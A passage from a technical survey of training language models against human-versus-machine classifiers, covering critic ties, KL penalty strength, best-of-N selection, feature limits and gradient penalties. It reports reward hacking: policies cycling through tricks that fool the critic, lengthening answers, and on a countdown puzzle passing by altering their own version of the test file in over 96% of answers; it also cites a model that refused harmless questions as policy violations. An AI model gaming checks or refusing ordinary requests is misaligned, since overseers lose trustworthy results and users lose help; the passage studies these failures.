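RARO shows the critic an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question and lets it declare a tie. The critic earns 1 for identifying the expert's answer, 0 for choosing the policy's and a fixed amount in between for a tie. If a tie earns 0.55, one of the values Cai and colleagues tested, the critic does better by declaring a tie whenever its chance of being right is below 55%, since guessing would earn 0.5 on average. The policy then gets the same fixed reward for every tied answer. The tie option therefore replaces a noisy reward with a nearly constant one when the policy has little left to learn.

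On DeepMath, a collection of math problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 41.3% accuracy with the full method, 38.6% without the tie option, and 36.9% when the critic read single answers instead of pairs. Each figure has an uncertainty of about 1.9 points from the choice of test questions, so these results alone are weak evidence for the tie option and somewhat better evidence for paired comparison.

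Cai and colleagues also saw the policy cycle through a fixed set of tricks that fooled the critic. When the critic trained only on recent answers, accuracy was 35.4%, about the same as with fine-tuning alone (35.7%). The cycling resembles the swings in story length, except that the policy moves among several tricks instead of back and forth along one property.

With the full method, rewards were steady on DeepMath and on an arithmetic puzzle similar to Damani and colleagues' countdown task. But in poetry writing, the policy's and critic's rewards both oscillated, and so did the reward on validation prompts, although it rose overall. GPT-5 still preferred the final model's poem to the expert's in 25.0% of comparisons, against 5.9% for fine-tuning. Cai and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best validation result, however, so we can't tell from this figure how much earlier or later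 checkpoints differed.

They suggest that some of the oscillation may be harmless, because many styles of poem can be equally good and the policy may be moving among them. Even if this is true, a user who gets the final checkpoint gets whichever style it has reached. Comparing the variety of poems at one checkpoint with the variety across checkpoints would help settle the question.

### Leaving things out and collapsing

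Retraining the classifier can also narrow a policy's output even when nothing malfunctions. Ye, Dong, Chi and colleagues showed this with a toy version of GAD, their adversarial distillation method. The teacher chose among the numbers 0 to 9, with several peaks in its probabilities. The student could represent only one bell-shaped peak, so it could not copy the teacher exactly.

The fine-tuned student spread its probability over all the outputs, including ones the teacher rarely chose, while the student trained with GAD concentrated on the part of the teacher's distribution that it could reproduce. Ye and colleagues describe this as learning the teacher's "reachable modes", where a mode is a peak in the distribution.

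Suppose the teacher chooses among three outputs, picking A 49% of the time, B 2% and C 49%. The student can either choose each equally often or choose A 96% of the time and the other two 2% each. Fine-tuning minimizes KL(teacher ‖ student), while an adversarial reward based on the log density ratio minimizes KL(student ‖ teacher).

| Student | KL(teacher ‖ student) | KL(student ‖ teacher) |
|---|---|---|
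| Spreads its choices evenly | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Concentrates on A | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Fine-tuning favors the even spread, because it penalizes the student heavily for leaving out C when the teacher often chooses it. The adversarial objective favors concentrating on A, because it penalizes the student mostly for outputs that the teacher rarely produces, such as B.

Mode collapse, by contrast, occurs when a policy could represent the variety in the demonstrations but training fails to preserve it. If the student in this example could copy all three probabilities exactly, doing so would make both KL values zero, and leaving out C would no longer be the best choice under either objective. A cleaner test for collapse would therefore let the student represent as many peaks as the teacher has. If it still learned only one, the cause would be training rather than limited capacity.

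Ye and colleagues argue that concentrating on reachable modes makes distillation more effective for language models. Their grades are consistent with this, but they did not measure the diversity of the models' answers, and they sampled at only one temperature, 0.8. If GAD narrowed the student's choices, a fine-tuned student sampled at a lower temperature might have closed part of the gap, as in Caccia and colleagues' comparison.

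### Why the reports disagree

Wiliński and colleagues saw no instability in any of their runs, and Ye and colleagues describe GAD as stable over thousands of steps. Damani and colleagues say they reduced instability through engineering but did not eliminate it.

| Experiment | Classifier | Text it reads | Source of demonstrations | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiliński and colleagues | Logistic regression | Eight features | Language models | No instability |
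| Ye and colleagues | Language model | Full answers | Language model | Stable, no reward exploitation |
| Damani and colleagues, full stories | Language model | Full stories | People | Large swings in length |
| Damani and colleagues, summaries | Language model | Summaries | People | Steadier |
| Cai and colleagues, puzzle | The policy itself | Pairs of answers | Language model | Steady rewards |
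| Cai and colleagues, poetry | The policy itself | Pairs of poems | People | Oscillating rewards |

The classifier's size doesn't explain this pattern. Wiliński and colleagues use a tiny regression, but Ye and colleagues report stable training in GAD with discriminators of up to 14 billion parameters. Damani and colleagues got both swings and steadier training from discriminators of the same size.

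The evidence suggests that longer runs oscillate less, though one might expect more. Wiliński and colleagues trained for 1,250 steps and Ye and colleagues for about 1,600 adversarial steps. Damani and colleagues made one pass over their data with 128 prompts per update, or only about 195 updates for stories.

The starting model is also unlikely to explain the swings that Damani and colleagues saw. They used Llama 3.1 8B for stories and found that Llama models did not train stably without a KL penalty. But Ye and colleagues trained the same model, also after fine-tuning and with the same penalty weight of 0.001, and report no such swings. For RARO, the starting model is harder to rule out. The oscillating poetry run used a 7-billion-parameter model, while the steady runs that Cai and colleagues plotted used a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

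The source of the demonstrations fits the table better, since both clear cases of oscillation involved creative writing by people. Many authors with different habits produce more varied text than one model does, so a classifier may have more properties to switch among. But genre could be the cause instead. Damani and colleagues describe no comparable swings in their experiments with bug fixes, which people also wrote. Training on stories written by a single model, with everything else unchanged, would distinguish between the two explanations.

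How quickly the classifier adapts may also matter. Wiliński and colleagues refit their regression at every step after a short warm-up, so it can reverse a weight almost immediately. In GAD, the discriminator trains on all eight of the student's answers to each prompt. Damani and colleagues train their discriminator on one randomly chosen answer from each group of eight, and skip updates when it is already accurate. The simplified theory predicts that slower adaptation would give the policy more time to overshoot, but nobody has compared these schedules on the same task.

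A run can also look stable because the policy has learned little. When Wiliński and colleagues started from the original instruct version of Gemma 3 4B, the distance between its features and those of the demonstrations fell by only 10%, compared with 69% for Qwen on the same prompts. The discriminator could still separate Gemma's answers from the demonstrations with an AUC near 0.8.

Finally, oscillation may have been easier to detect in some studies than in others. Wiliński and colleagues plotted answer length averaged over 50 steps at a time, which would largely hide a 40-step cycle. In Damani and colleagues' story run, a cycle of that length would take up about a fifth of the training.

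## Keeping the policy close to its starting model

In theory, a policy trained against a frozen classifier matches the demonstrations only if the KL coefficient β is about 1. Studies that train language models on classifier scores use values between 0 and 0.01. A penalty that weak can keep the text from turning into nonsense, but it does little to stop answers from getting longer or to prevent reward hacking. A gentler use of a fixed score is to choose among finished responses without training the policy.

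### The coefficients in use

| Study | β | Reward | Advantages divided by standard deviation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, bug fixes and countdown | 0 | D if the answer passes, otherwise 0 | No |
| Damani and colleagues, stories | 0.001 | D if the answer passes, otherwise 0 | No |
| Ye and colleagues, GAD | 0.001 | Raw pairwise score | Yes |
| Ma and colleagues | 0.001 | Raw pairwise score | Yes |
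| Wiliński and colleagues | 0.01 | log D | Probably, since their software does so by default |

The nonzero coefficients can't be compared directly with β = 1, although they are numerically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. The value of 1 applies to a reward in log-odds, which differs more between texts than D or log D does. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation changes the units again.

Write s for the standard deviation of the scores in a group. After the division, training in effect maximizes

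average reward ÷ s − β × KL

Multiplying by s doesn't change which policy is best, so this is equivalent to maximizing

average reward − βs × KL

The effective coefficient is therefore βs. If the scores in a group have a standard deviation of 2, a β of 0.001 acts like 0.002. It would act like 1 only if the standard deviation were 1,000, which is implausibly large for a log density ratio. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore prevents an exact comparison, but it can't explain the gap.

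The effective coefficient also varies across prompts and over time. When a policy begins to repeat itself, the scores within each group move closer together, s falls, and the penalty weakens.

A rough calculation suggests that the penalty in these studies hardly determines where the policy ends up. Suppose that the scores of the starting model's answers to a prompt follow a bell curve and that training divides them by their standard deviation. The best policy then raises the average score by 1/β standard deviations, at a KL divergence of 1/(2β²) nats (the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural). That is one standard deviation and half a nat for β = 1, but 100 standard deviations and 5,000 nats for β = 0.01. Real scores don't extend that far, so the bell-curve assumption fails long before the gain reaches 100 standard deviations.

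In practice, the amount of training probably limits how far the policy moves from its starting model. Damani and colleagues use a learning rate of 0.0000005 and make one pass over their data. Ye and colleagues use 0.000001 and choose a checkpoint whose answers have an acceptable length, which is a form of early stopping if the answers later grow too long. GRPO also has a clipping rule that limits how far an update can move the policy from the version that wrote the responses, but it matters only if training reuses a batch for several updates, and Damani and colleagues use each batch once.

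### A penalty in place of a classifier

Damani and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty could replace their retrained discriminator. They fine-tuned a model on the demonstrations, then trained it on the pass-or-fail check alone, with the fine-tuned model as the reference policy. They compared runs at β = 0, 0.001 and 0.01 with VARL, their method that adds the discriminator, at β = 0.001.

On the countdown puzzle, the cheating rate stayed above 96% at all three settings, compared with 1% for VARL. The rate is the share of answers that pass the policy's own version of the test file minus the share that pass the original. Fewer than 4% of answers were therefore correct at all three settings, down from about 20% before reinforcement learning.

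A simple model suggests that these penalties were far too weak to prevent cheating. In this model, the policy can either cheat, which always passes, or try honestly, which passes 60% of the time, the accuracy VARL reached. Cheating earns 0.4 more on average, so the best policy multiplies the starting odds of cheating by e^(0.4/β). At β = 0.01, that factor is about 2 × 10¹⁷, so even a model that initially cheated on one in a million answers would end up cheating almost every time. If the starting model cheated on 1% of its answers, holding the rate to 50% would require a β of about 0.09, and holding it to 2% would require about 0.6.

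The sweep is therefore good evidence that the usual coefficients don't prevent cheating, but we can't infer much from it about what a strong penalty would do. Such a penalty might also have kept the policy from learning the puzzle.

In story writing, raising the penalty weight β brought the mix of tones, genres and other labeled features closer to that of human stories, but it reduced the gain in win rate. Even at β = 0.01, the stories were farther from the human mix than VARL's. With no penalty, the policy gained more reward and drifted farther from human writing.

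The reference policy may be part of the difficulty. Damani and colleagues found that, by the same measure, the fine-tuned model's stories were farther from human ones than the original model's were. The penalty pulls the policy toward the fine-tuned model, including its faults, and can't restore a habit of human writing that the fine-tuned model lacks. A discriminator compares the policy's stories directly with human stories.

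These runs tested the penalty as a substitute for a classifier, and their reward came from a test file or a judge model. None of them shows how a stronger penalty would affect a policy trained with a frozen discriminator as its reward.

### Does KL overlook the text as a whole?

Damani and colleagues explain these results by arguing that KL constrains a model token by token, while style and structure are properties of the whole text. An answer that reuses most of the fine-tuned model's words and local patterns can therefore have low KL and still be an obvious cheat when read as a whole.

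The mathematics doesn't support the contrast between tokens and whole texts. A model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each token given the tokens before it, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum:

KL(policy ‖ reference) = average over responses of the sum, over tokens, of log(policy's probability ÷ reference's probability)

The KL divergence between whole responses equals this sum, so a penalty on whole responses would be the same size. Starting to cheat also necessarily raises the divergence. If the reference policy cheats in 1% of answers and the trained policy in 96%, the divergence must be at least 4.3 nats, whatever else the answers contain.

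But at β = 0.01, 4.3 nats lowers the reward by only 0.043, while cheating raises it by far more. The penalty depends on how improbable a departure is under the reference policy, and a harmful departure can be much more probable than a harmless one. The figures below are invented to show the scale. For comparison, the reward in VARL never exceeds 1.

| Departure from the starting model | KL in nats | Charge at β = 0.001 | Charge at β = 0.01 |
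|---|---|---|---|
| Always cheating, where the starting model cheats in 1% of answers | 4.6 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Writing on past ten points where the starting model would stop 90% of the time | 23 | 0.023 | 0.23 |
| Slightly different wording throughout a 500-token answer, at 0.05 nats per token | 25 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| 500 tokens of nonsense, at 5 nats per token | 2,500 | 2.5 | 25 |

Cheating depends on one decision. After that decision, the reference policy would continue in much the same way as the trained policy, so later tokens add little to the penalty. Nonsense adds to the penalty at every token, and even with the weakest coefficient in the table, the total outweighs any reward gained. This could explain why Damani and colleagues needed only β = 0.001 to train Llama stably on stories, while a coefficient ten times as large did nothing to prevent cheating.

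The penalty for longer answers is also small. In Wiliński and colleagues' frozen run from the fine-tuned model, the discriminator could barely separate the two sources at first, so log D started near −0.7 for a typical answer and could rise by about 0.7 to its maximum of 0. A penalty like the 0.23 in the table would not have stopped the policy from lengthening its answers, and dividing the reward by a standard deviation below 1 would have made the penalty even smaller relative to the reward.

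So Damani and colleagues' argument holds in a narrower form. KL measures how much a policy has changed, regardless of whether the change matters. The same would be true of a penalty calculated over whole responses.

GRPO normally adds the penalty for diverging from the starting model to the loss separately at each token, taking the preceding text as given. The update therefore discourages a next token that is unlikely under the starting model, but not a token that leads into text where later choices diverge. A penalty on the full response would discourage both. The difference might matter for a style that builds up over a long story, but probably not for cheating, where most of the penalty falls on the decision to cheat.

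### Stronger penalties on other fixed scores

No published experiment appears to have varied β while training a language model against a frozen human-versus-machine text classifier. The closest is the image experiment by Beltran-Velez and colleagues described earlier, where the best β for one measure was between 0.1 and 0.2. Text experiments have varied the penalty, but with other kinds of fixed score.

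OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), used a reward model fitted to human preferences and had people rate the results. KL penalty coefficients of 0 and 2 both gave poor ratings, and the best values were around 0.01 and 0.02. Because the ratings came from people and not the reward model, they are evidence that a fixed reward model can need a penalty.

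*SuperHF* (2023) tried ten penalty coefficients between 0 and 0.4, again with a preference reward model. The average test reward was −2.86 with no penalty, −2.77 at 0.1, −1.85 at 0.2 and −2.13 at 0.4. The paper attributes the low rewards at small coefficients to unstable training. These results suggest that a penalty can help the policy score higher on the reward it is trained on, although in theory a weaker penalty should allow a higher score. The paper kept the other training settings fixed at those of its best-performing run, which probably favors coefficients close to that run's.

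The same paper gives an example of collapse from its own training method, which repeatedly fine-tunes the model on high-scoring outputs instead of using reinforcement learning. When asked how an ice cream machine works, a model trained without a penalty replied that the conversation violated community standards. It gave nearly the same reply to almost every hostile question and to some harmless ones.

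The best coefficient was about ten times larger in SuperHF than in the InstructGPT experiment. Differences in reward scale and training method could easily explain the gap, so neither value is a good default for a discriminator.

*Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) covered a range of β closer to the one theory suggests for frozen classifiers. It trained models to write positive movie reviews at six values from 0.025 to 1 and scored the reviews with a fixed sentiment classifier. But it treated the classifier's score as ground truth, so the experiment couldn't show whether a model had learned to fool the classifier.

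Wiliński and colleagues ran a baseline that is nearer in subject. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Here, the preferred answer in each pair was GPT-5.1's and the rejected one was a saved answer from the Qwen policy. DPO uses the policy itself as the classifier, with the score

s(y) = β × log(π(y) ÷ π₀(y))

where π is the policy and π₀ the reference. With the pairwise loss, the best score is the log density ratio between preferred and rejected answers. If the reference policy wrote the rejected answers, solving for π gives the same best policy as a perfect frozen classifier with the same β. Wiliński and colleagues set β to 0.5, at least 50 times the coefficients in the first table. In theory, the policy should still overshoot at 0.5, but much less than at 0.01.

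After DPO, the fine-tuned model won 82.0% of comparisons with the original instruct model. It had won 79.0% before any further training, 58.1% after training against the frozen discriminator, and 85.8% after training against the retrained one. Fixed negatives therefore don't necessarily ruin a fine-tuned policy. When training started from the instruct model, though, the win rate was only 46.9% with DPO, compared with 67.0% with the frozen discriminator. DPO also used raw text instead of eight features and trained for 250 steps instead of 1,250, so the larger β may not be what prevented a collapse.

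### Choosing among finished responses

In best-of-N selection, the classifier picks the highest-scoring of N responses to a prompt. This multiplies the probability of any text by at most N, because the text has to be among the N samples. With 16 samples, an exploit that the model writes once in a million responses appears in at most 16 in a million selected responses.

The classifier also scores text similar to its training negatives, because all the candidates come from the model that generated those negatives. A policy's output moves away from that text during training.

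If no two responses have the same score, the KL divergence between the selected responses and the model's ordinary output is at most

log N − (N − 1) ÷ N

For N = 16, this is about 1.84 nats. Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, a trained policy would need a β of about 0.52 to stay within that divergence. Selection is gentle largely because it changes the output little, so a policy trained with a comparably strong penalty might be gentle too.

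*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) aims to show mathematically that best-of-N selection and the best policy under a KL limit produce long texts with nearly the same mix of tokens. The analysis assumes that the model draws each token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) examines whether the two methods still agree when each token can depend on earlier ones. A classifier's judgment of a story is unlikely to be a simple sum over its words, so the similarity is at best a rough guide for discriminators.

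In Wiliński and colleagues' selection experiment, described earlier, the overall win rate was 58.2%. The rate was 62.7% for answers to children (95% interval 57.2 to 67.8) and 54.1% for answers to adults (48.8 to 59.3), so the gain for adults could be chance. If the judge had agreed completely with the discriminator, the chosen answer would have won every time. The experimenters tried to vary the 16 candidates by using eight versions of each prompt and temperatures from 0.85 to 1.05, but the answers were still much alike. They used GPT-OSS-20B, which was not one of the models they trained, so the result doesn't show whether selection or training makes better use of the same frozen score.

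Selection can still overshoot if N is large, because it always takes the top score. An older method avoids this by drawing one of the candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores. Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues described it in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (2020). They kept a language model fixed and trained a classifier to tell human text from the model's samples. They then defined a new distribution:

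p(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(s(y))

Here s is the classifier's log-odds score. This is the formula for the best policy at β = 1, so with a perfect classifier it matches the distribution of human text exactly, without any reinforcement learning. One can sample from it approximately by drawing many texts from the fixed model and picking one with probability proportional to e^(s(y)). Deng and colleagues reported lower perplexity than ordinary language models on two datasets, and human raters judged the text to be better.

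The table compares the two methods on the earlier example, in which 5% of human texts and 0.1% of the model's have a quirk. It gives the share of chosen texts with the quirk, calculated for a perfect classifier.

| Candidates per prompt | Taking the top score | Drawing in proportion to e^(s(y)) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 51 | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.8% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 5.0% |

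Taking the top-scoring candidate happens to match the human rate at 51 candidates and exceeds it with more. The weighted draw approaches 5% and stays there, but it needs about 1,000 candidates to get close. It has to generate that many again for every response, whereas a trained policy writes only one.

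## Limiting what the classifier can see and how sharply it can react

Besides restraining the policy with a KL penalty, developers can restrain the classifier by limiting what it reads, how complicated a distinction it can learn, or how steeply its score changes between similar texts. Limits on input are the most effective at keeping surface features out of the reward, while limits on capacity and slope mainly keep the reward informative and the training steady. Every limit also hides some real differences between the policy's text and the demonstrations.

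| Limit | How developers impose it | Failure it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Chosen features, summaries | Reward for surface features | Nothing corrects differences in whatever the input omits |
| Capacity | Smaller model, linear output layer, information bottleneck | Scores that separate the sources but rank the policy's own texts arbitrarily | Subtle differences go unpunished |
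| Slope | Gradient penalty, spectral normalization | Oscillation, and large score gaps between similar texts | The score understates real differences that depend on small changes |

### Choosing what the classifier reads

A discriminator that reads raw text can rely on any statistical difference between the demonstrations and the policy's outputs. Damani and colleagues warn that relying on verbosity, word choice and formatting can destabilize training and teach superficial habits. They therefore apply a function φ to each text and give the discriminator only the result. Training then pushes the policy to match how often each value of φ occurs in the demonstrations, regardless of the rest of the text.

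How much φ removes depends on the task. For stories it produces a summary, which made training steadier than full text did. For bug fixes it removes only the reasoning that the model writes before its code. The programmers' fixes contain no such reasoning, so a discriminator that received it could identify every model answer from the reasoning alone.

A short list of named features also lets a developer check which ones raise the reward, which is how Wiliński and colleagues found the positive weights on length. They caution that restricting the features doesn't prevent over-optimization, because the policy can still exploit the ones that remain. Two of their eight features are grades from another model, so a policy that exploited the grader's mistakes would get a higher reward. Inspecting the weights wouldn't reveal this, since a developer would expect a positive weight on helpfulness.

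Leaving a feature out has the opposite risk. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues found that their generator, ScratchGAN, produced too few short and long sentences. Its discriminator processed one word at a time and could in principle have learned to count them, but it didn't correct the problem. When they added a signal that encoded each word's position, the generator's sentence lengths came much closer to those of real text, though they were still slightly too short.

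Wiliński and colleagues could drop length with little loss, while de Masson d'Autume and colleagues had to make length easier to detect. Retraining may explain part of the difference, since a retrained classifier, unlike a frozen one, stops rewarding length once the policy goes too far.

### Matching features without a classifier

*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the features but trains no classifier. Its method, energy-based fine-tuning, runs a prompt and its continuation through a frozen copy of the starting model and collects the internal activations at a quarter, half and three quarters of the copy's depth into a long vector, φ. Training reduces the squared distance between the policy's average φ and the demonstration's φ.

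For each prompt, the policy writes n continuations. The reward for continuation j is

reward = 2 φ(j) · φ(demonstration) − (2 ÷ (n − 1)) × sum over the other continuations k of φ(j) · φ(k)

where the dot product is large when two lists of numbers are similar. A continuation therefore earns reward for resembling the demonstration and loses reward for resembling the policy's other continuations.

The earlier example of a quirk that appears in 5% of human texts shows how this works. Suppose that φ is a single number, 1 if the quirk is present and 0 if it isn't, and that the policy uses the quirk at rate q. Averaged over demonstrations, a text with the quirk gets a reward of 2 × (0.05 − q), and a text without it gets zero. The reward for the quirk is therefore 0.098 when q is 0.1%, zero when q is 5%, and −0.30 when q is 20%. It turns negative when the policy uses the quirk more often than humans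 do. The reward from a well-fitted retrained classifier should change sign at the same point, but this reward does so without any refitting.

Jelassi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming problems with reference solutions. When the model always chose the most probable token, it scored 54.8% on their coding benchmarks with their method, compared with 48.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 53.5% after reinforcement learning on unit tests. Each figure is the best result for its method. After training on raw GitHub code, which had no unit tests, the model scored 54.8% with their method and 50.4% with fine-tuning.

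These are good results for a reward with no correctness signal, but they don't show that fixed features work better than a retrained discriminator, because the experiments included no discriminator. They also provide little evidence about length exploitation. The policy wrote continuations of only eight tokens, each compared with a demonstration segment of the same length, so it couldn't earn reward by writing more.

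The method is also limited by its features. If matching the average features is enough to match the whole distribution, the policy can't score well by copying some statistics while differing on others. Jelassi and colleagues assume that their activations nearly meet this condition, but they don't prove it. If the policy produced text with the right average activations but some other fault, no new classifier would be trained to detect that fault.

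### Too strong and too weak

A classifier that perfectly separates human from machine output can be a poor reward. In image generation, the generator learns from the slope of the classifier's score. *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) cites a proof that if the distributions of real and generated images don't overlap, the best classifier's slope is zero almost everywhere, so the generator gets no direction in which to improve.

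With text the problem is different, because the policy learns from differences between scores. Suppose D is 0.001 for one of the policy's answers and 0.002 for another. The two rewards differ by only 0.001 if the reward is D, but by 0.69 if it is log D, so the log D reward isn't flat.

The larger difference may be arbitrary, however. If a classifier trained with the pairwise loss scores the demonstration 5 and two policy answers −3 and −2, the losses are 0.0003 and 0.0009. Swapping the two answers' scores would leave the total loss the same, and moving either score by a point would barely change it. Once the classifier separates all the policy's answers from the demonstrations, the loss does almost nothing to make it rank those answers correctly. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, then turns an arbitrary ranking into full-sized updates.

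A classifier can also be too weak to detect a difference between the demonstrations and the policy's answers. Suppose that half of the demonstrations have 200 tokens and half have 800, while all of the policy's answers have 500. A classifier whose score is a linear function of length can't tell the two sources apart, because their average lengths are equal. It can if it also receives the square of the length, because the average square is 340,000 for the demonstrations and 250,000 for the policy. A policy trained against the simpler classifier could keep writing 500-token answers indefinitely.

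In theory, then, the best capacity lies somewhere in between. Tests with language models suggest that developers gain little by making the classifier larger than the policy. In tests of GAD, Ye and colleagues replaced a 3-billion-parameter discriminator with a 7-billion one for their 3-billion student, and a 7-billion discriminator with a 14-billion one for their 7-billion student. Neither change improved the grades. Jelassi and colleagues also saw little change when they took features for their 1.5-billion-parameter policy from a 7-billion-parameter model. Even features from a network with random weights did only modestly worse.

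None of these comparisons limited the discriminator's capacity by making it smaller than the policy. The closest evidence comes from simulated robots. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents to imitate demonstrations of tasks such as walking and opening a door. Discriminators with a single hidden layer gave the best results on every task. Narrower layers did significantly better when the demonstrations came from a person, but width mattered little when they came from another trained agent.

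A developer can limit a classifier's capacity without shrinking the model by freezing its internal layers and training only a linear output layer. The classifier can then only reweight features that the frozen model computes. This resembles energy-based fine-tuning, except that the weights are learned over repeated training steps, whereas energy-based fine-tuning takes them directly from the current difference in averages. Baseten trained only the output layer in its replication of GAD, where answer length stayed stable.

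### An information budget

Peng and colleagues restrict how much information about each input reaches the classifier's final decision. An encoder converts an input x into a bell-shaped distribution over codes, and the classifier receives a random code z drawn from it. Wider distributions overlap more across inputs, which makes it harder to recover x from z.

The training program keeps the average information below a budget I_c by minimizing

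logistic loss + κ × (average KL(code distribution for x ‖ standard bell curve) − I_c)

The average KL divergence is an upper bound on the information that z carries about x. After each step, the program raises the penalty weight κ if this average is above the budget and lowers κ, but never below zero, if the average is under the budget. The developer therefore chooses the budget instead of κ. Peng and colleagues found this automatic adjustment critical, and the method did better than adding a fixed amount of noise to the inputs.

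Telling two equally common sources apart perfectly takes one bit of information, so a limit below one bit prevents perfect separation. By a standard bound in information theory, the classifier can be right at most 89% of the time with half a bit, and at most 68% with a tenth of a bit. Software usually computes the KL divergence with natural logarithms, so one bit appears as about 0.69.

Peng and colleagues report significant improvements in image generation and in imitating movement, including from raw video, but they didn't test text. The method might transfer badly to a frozen text classifier. A classifier that receives only a little information about each sample should keep whatever separates the sources best, and in text this may well be a surface feature such as length. A frozen classifier would then go on rewarding that feature. If retraining continued, the policy would correct the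 most obvious difference, and the next refit could pick up another.

### Penalizing steep scores

A gradient penalty adds a term to the classifier's loss that grows with the slope of its score. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017), by Ishaan Gulrajani and colleagues, introduced the best-known version, called WGAN-GP:

penalty = λ × average of (‖∇s(x̂)‖ − 1)²

Here s is the score, ∇s is its gradient (the direction and steepness of its fastest increase), and ‖∇s‖ is the steepness alone. Each x̂ is a random point on the straight line between a real example and a generated one. The penalty is lowest when the steepness at these points is 1.

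Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, propose a simpler penalty called R1:

penalty = (γ ÷ 2) × average over real examples of ‖∇s(x)‖²

The R1 penalty pushes the slope toward 0 instead of 1 and needs only real examples. The R2 penalty has the same form but averages over generated examples.

Spectral normalization limits the classifier's slope by rescaling its weights. A neural network passes its input through a series of matrices, and each matrix has a maximum factor by which it can stretch the difference between two inputs. If two successive matrices have maximum factors of 3 and 2, together they can stretch a difference by up to 6. Spectral normalization divides each matrix by its maximum factor, so that none can stretch a difference. In a simple network, this limits the slope everywhere. This guarantee doesn't directly apply to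 the transformers behind current language models, because their attention layers also multiply inputs by one another.

### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder and colleagues explain why slope matters with an example in which each model has one parameter. Every real data point is 0. The generator always outputs θ, and the classifier gives a number x the score ψx. Training should end with θ = 0, where the generator matches the data, and ψ = 0, where the classifier gives every number the same score.

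With the logistic loss and very small steps, the two parameters change at these rates:

- θ changes at the rate ψ × σ(ψθ)
- ψ changes at the rate −θ × σ(ψθ)

where σ is the same function as in the pairwise loss. Suppose that training starts at θ = 1 and ψ = 0.

1. The generator's output is too large, so ψ becomes negative and smaller numbers get higher scores.
2. θ falls toward 0. As long as it is positive, ψ keeps getting more negative.
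3. When θ reaches 0, the output is perfect but ψ is at its most negative, so the generator moves straight past 0.
4. The output is now too small, and ψ begins to rise. By the time ψ is back to 0, θ has reached −1.
5. The same thing happens in the other direction, and the cycle repeats.

θ² + ψ² never changes, so the two parameters move in a circle around the solution. Larger steps make things worse. If both models update at once, they spiral outward at any learning rate. If they take turns, they cycle without getting closer to the solution, and letting the classifier learn faster didn't help. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) confirms that the pairwise loss produces the same motion.

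If θ is how much longer the policy's stories are than human ones, this is the same pattern as the swings in story length described earlier. In the theory section's worked example, which assumed that each refit was perfect, small policy steps were enough to prevent growing oscillation. In the Dirac-GAN, the classifier always lags behind the policy because its weight accumulates every past error. When the policy's stories reach human length, that weight still reflects the earlier errors.

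The score's slope is ψ everywhere, so the R1 penalty is (γ ÷ 2) × ψ², and it adds −γψ to the rate at which ψ changes. Near the solution, two numbers called eigenvalues describe the motion:

−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − f′(0)²)

f′(0) depends on the loss and equals ½ for the logistic loss. A negative real part means the distance to the solution shrinks, and an imaginary part means the parameters rotate around it. The table lists results for four penalties.

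| γ | Eigenvalues | Motion near the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | Circles without end |
| 0.2 | −0.1 ± 0.49i | Spirals inward, with about 28% of the distance left after each turn |
| 1 | −0.5, twice | Approaches without circling |
| 4 | −0.06 and −3.94 | Approaches without circling, about eight times as slowly as at γ = 1 |

A penalty that is too strong is therefore also a mistake. It causes a further problem when training includes a KL penalty, because a flattened classifier opposes the KL penalty with less force. Suppose that a force β × (θ − θ₀) pulls the generator back toward its starting point θ₀, as a KL penalty would for bell curves of unit width. The generator then stops short of the solution by a fraction 4βγ ÷ (1 + 4βγ) of its starting distance. At γ = 1, this is about 4% for β = 0.01 and 29% for β = 0.1.

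WGAN-GP doesn't converge in this example. It pushes the steepness toward 1 even when the generator is perfect, so the classifier can't settle on a flat score. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that WGAN-GP works well in practice. For larger networks, they prove that training with R1 or R2 converges if it starts close enough to a solution and the generator can reproduce the data exactly. In their image experiments, training without a penalty quickly led to mode collapse, while training with R1 remained stable.

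Energy-based fine-tuning would avoid the circle in another way. In this example, its reward would have a slope of −2θ, recalculated from the generator's current output. The slope would reach zero when the error does, so θ would move straight toward 0.

### What smoothness can do for text

A gradient penalty uses the derivative of the classifier's score with respect to its input, which does not exist for text because tokens are discrete. A developer has to differentiate with respect to the embeddings, the vectors the classifier substitutes for tokens, or the hidden states in a later layer.

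WGAN-GP is awkward to apply to these vectors because a point halfway between the embeddings of two answers corresponds to no text, and answers of different lengths don't line up. R1 avoids both problems by measuring the slope only at the demonstrations. With either penalty, training the classifier's embeddings could weaken the limit, since larger embeddings and smaller weights after them can lower the measured slope without changing the scores. Distances between embeddings are also a poor measure of meaning, since adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence while changing few of its vectors.

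A more basic doubt is whether a smooth score helps a text policy. Unlike an image generator, the policy learns only from the scores of finished answers, and its gradient never passes through the classifier's input.

A policy gradient still estimates the slope of the classifier's score, by comparing the scores of different answers. For example, if the longer answers in a group score higher, training makes long answers more probable. In the Dirac-GAN, if the generator's outputs were scattered around θ and it learned only from their scores, the average update would still be proportional to ψ, with more noise. The penalty should therefore damp oscillation in text too, if it flattens the score along properties that vary among the policy's answers. Flattening the score at points between embeddings, where no answer falls, may have no effect.

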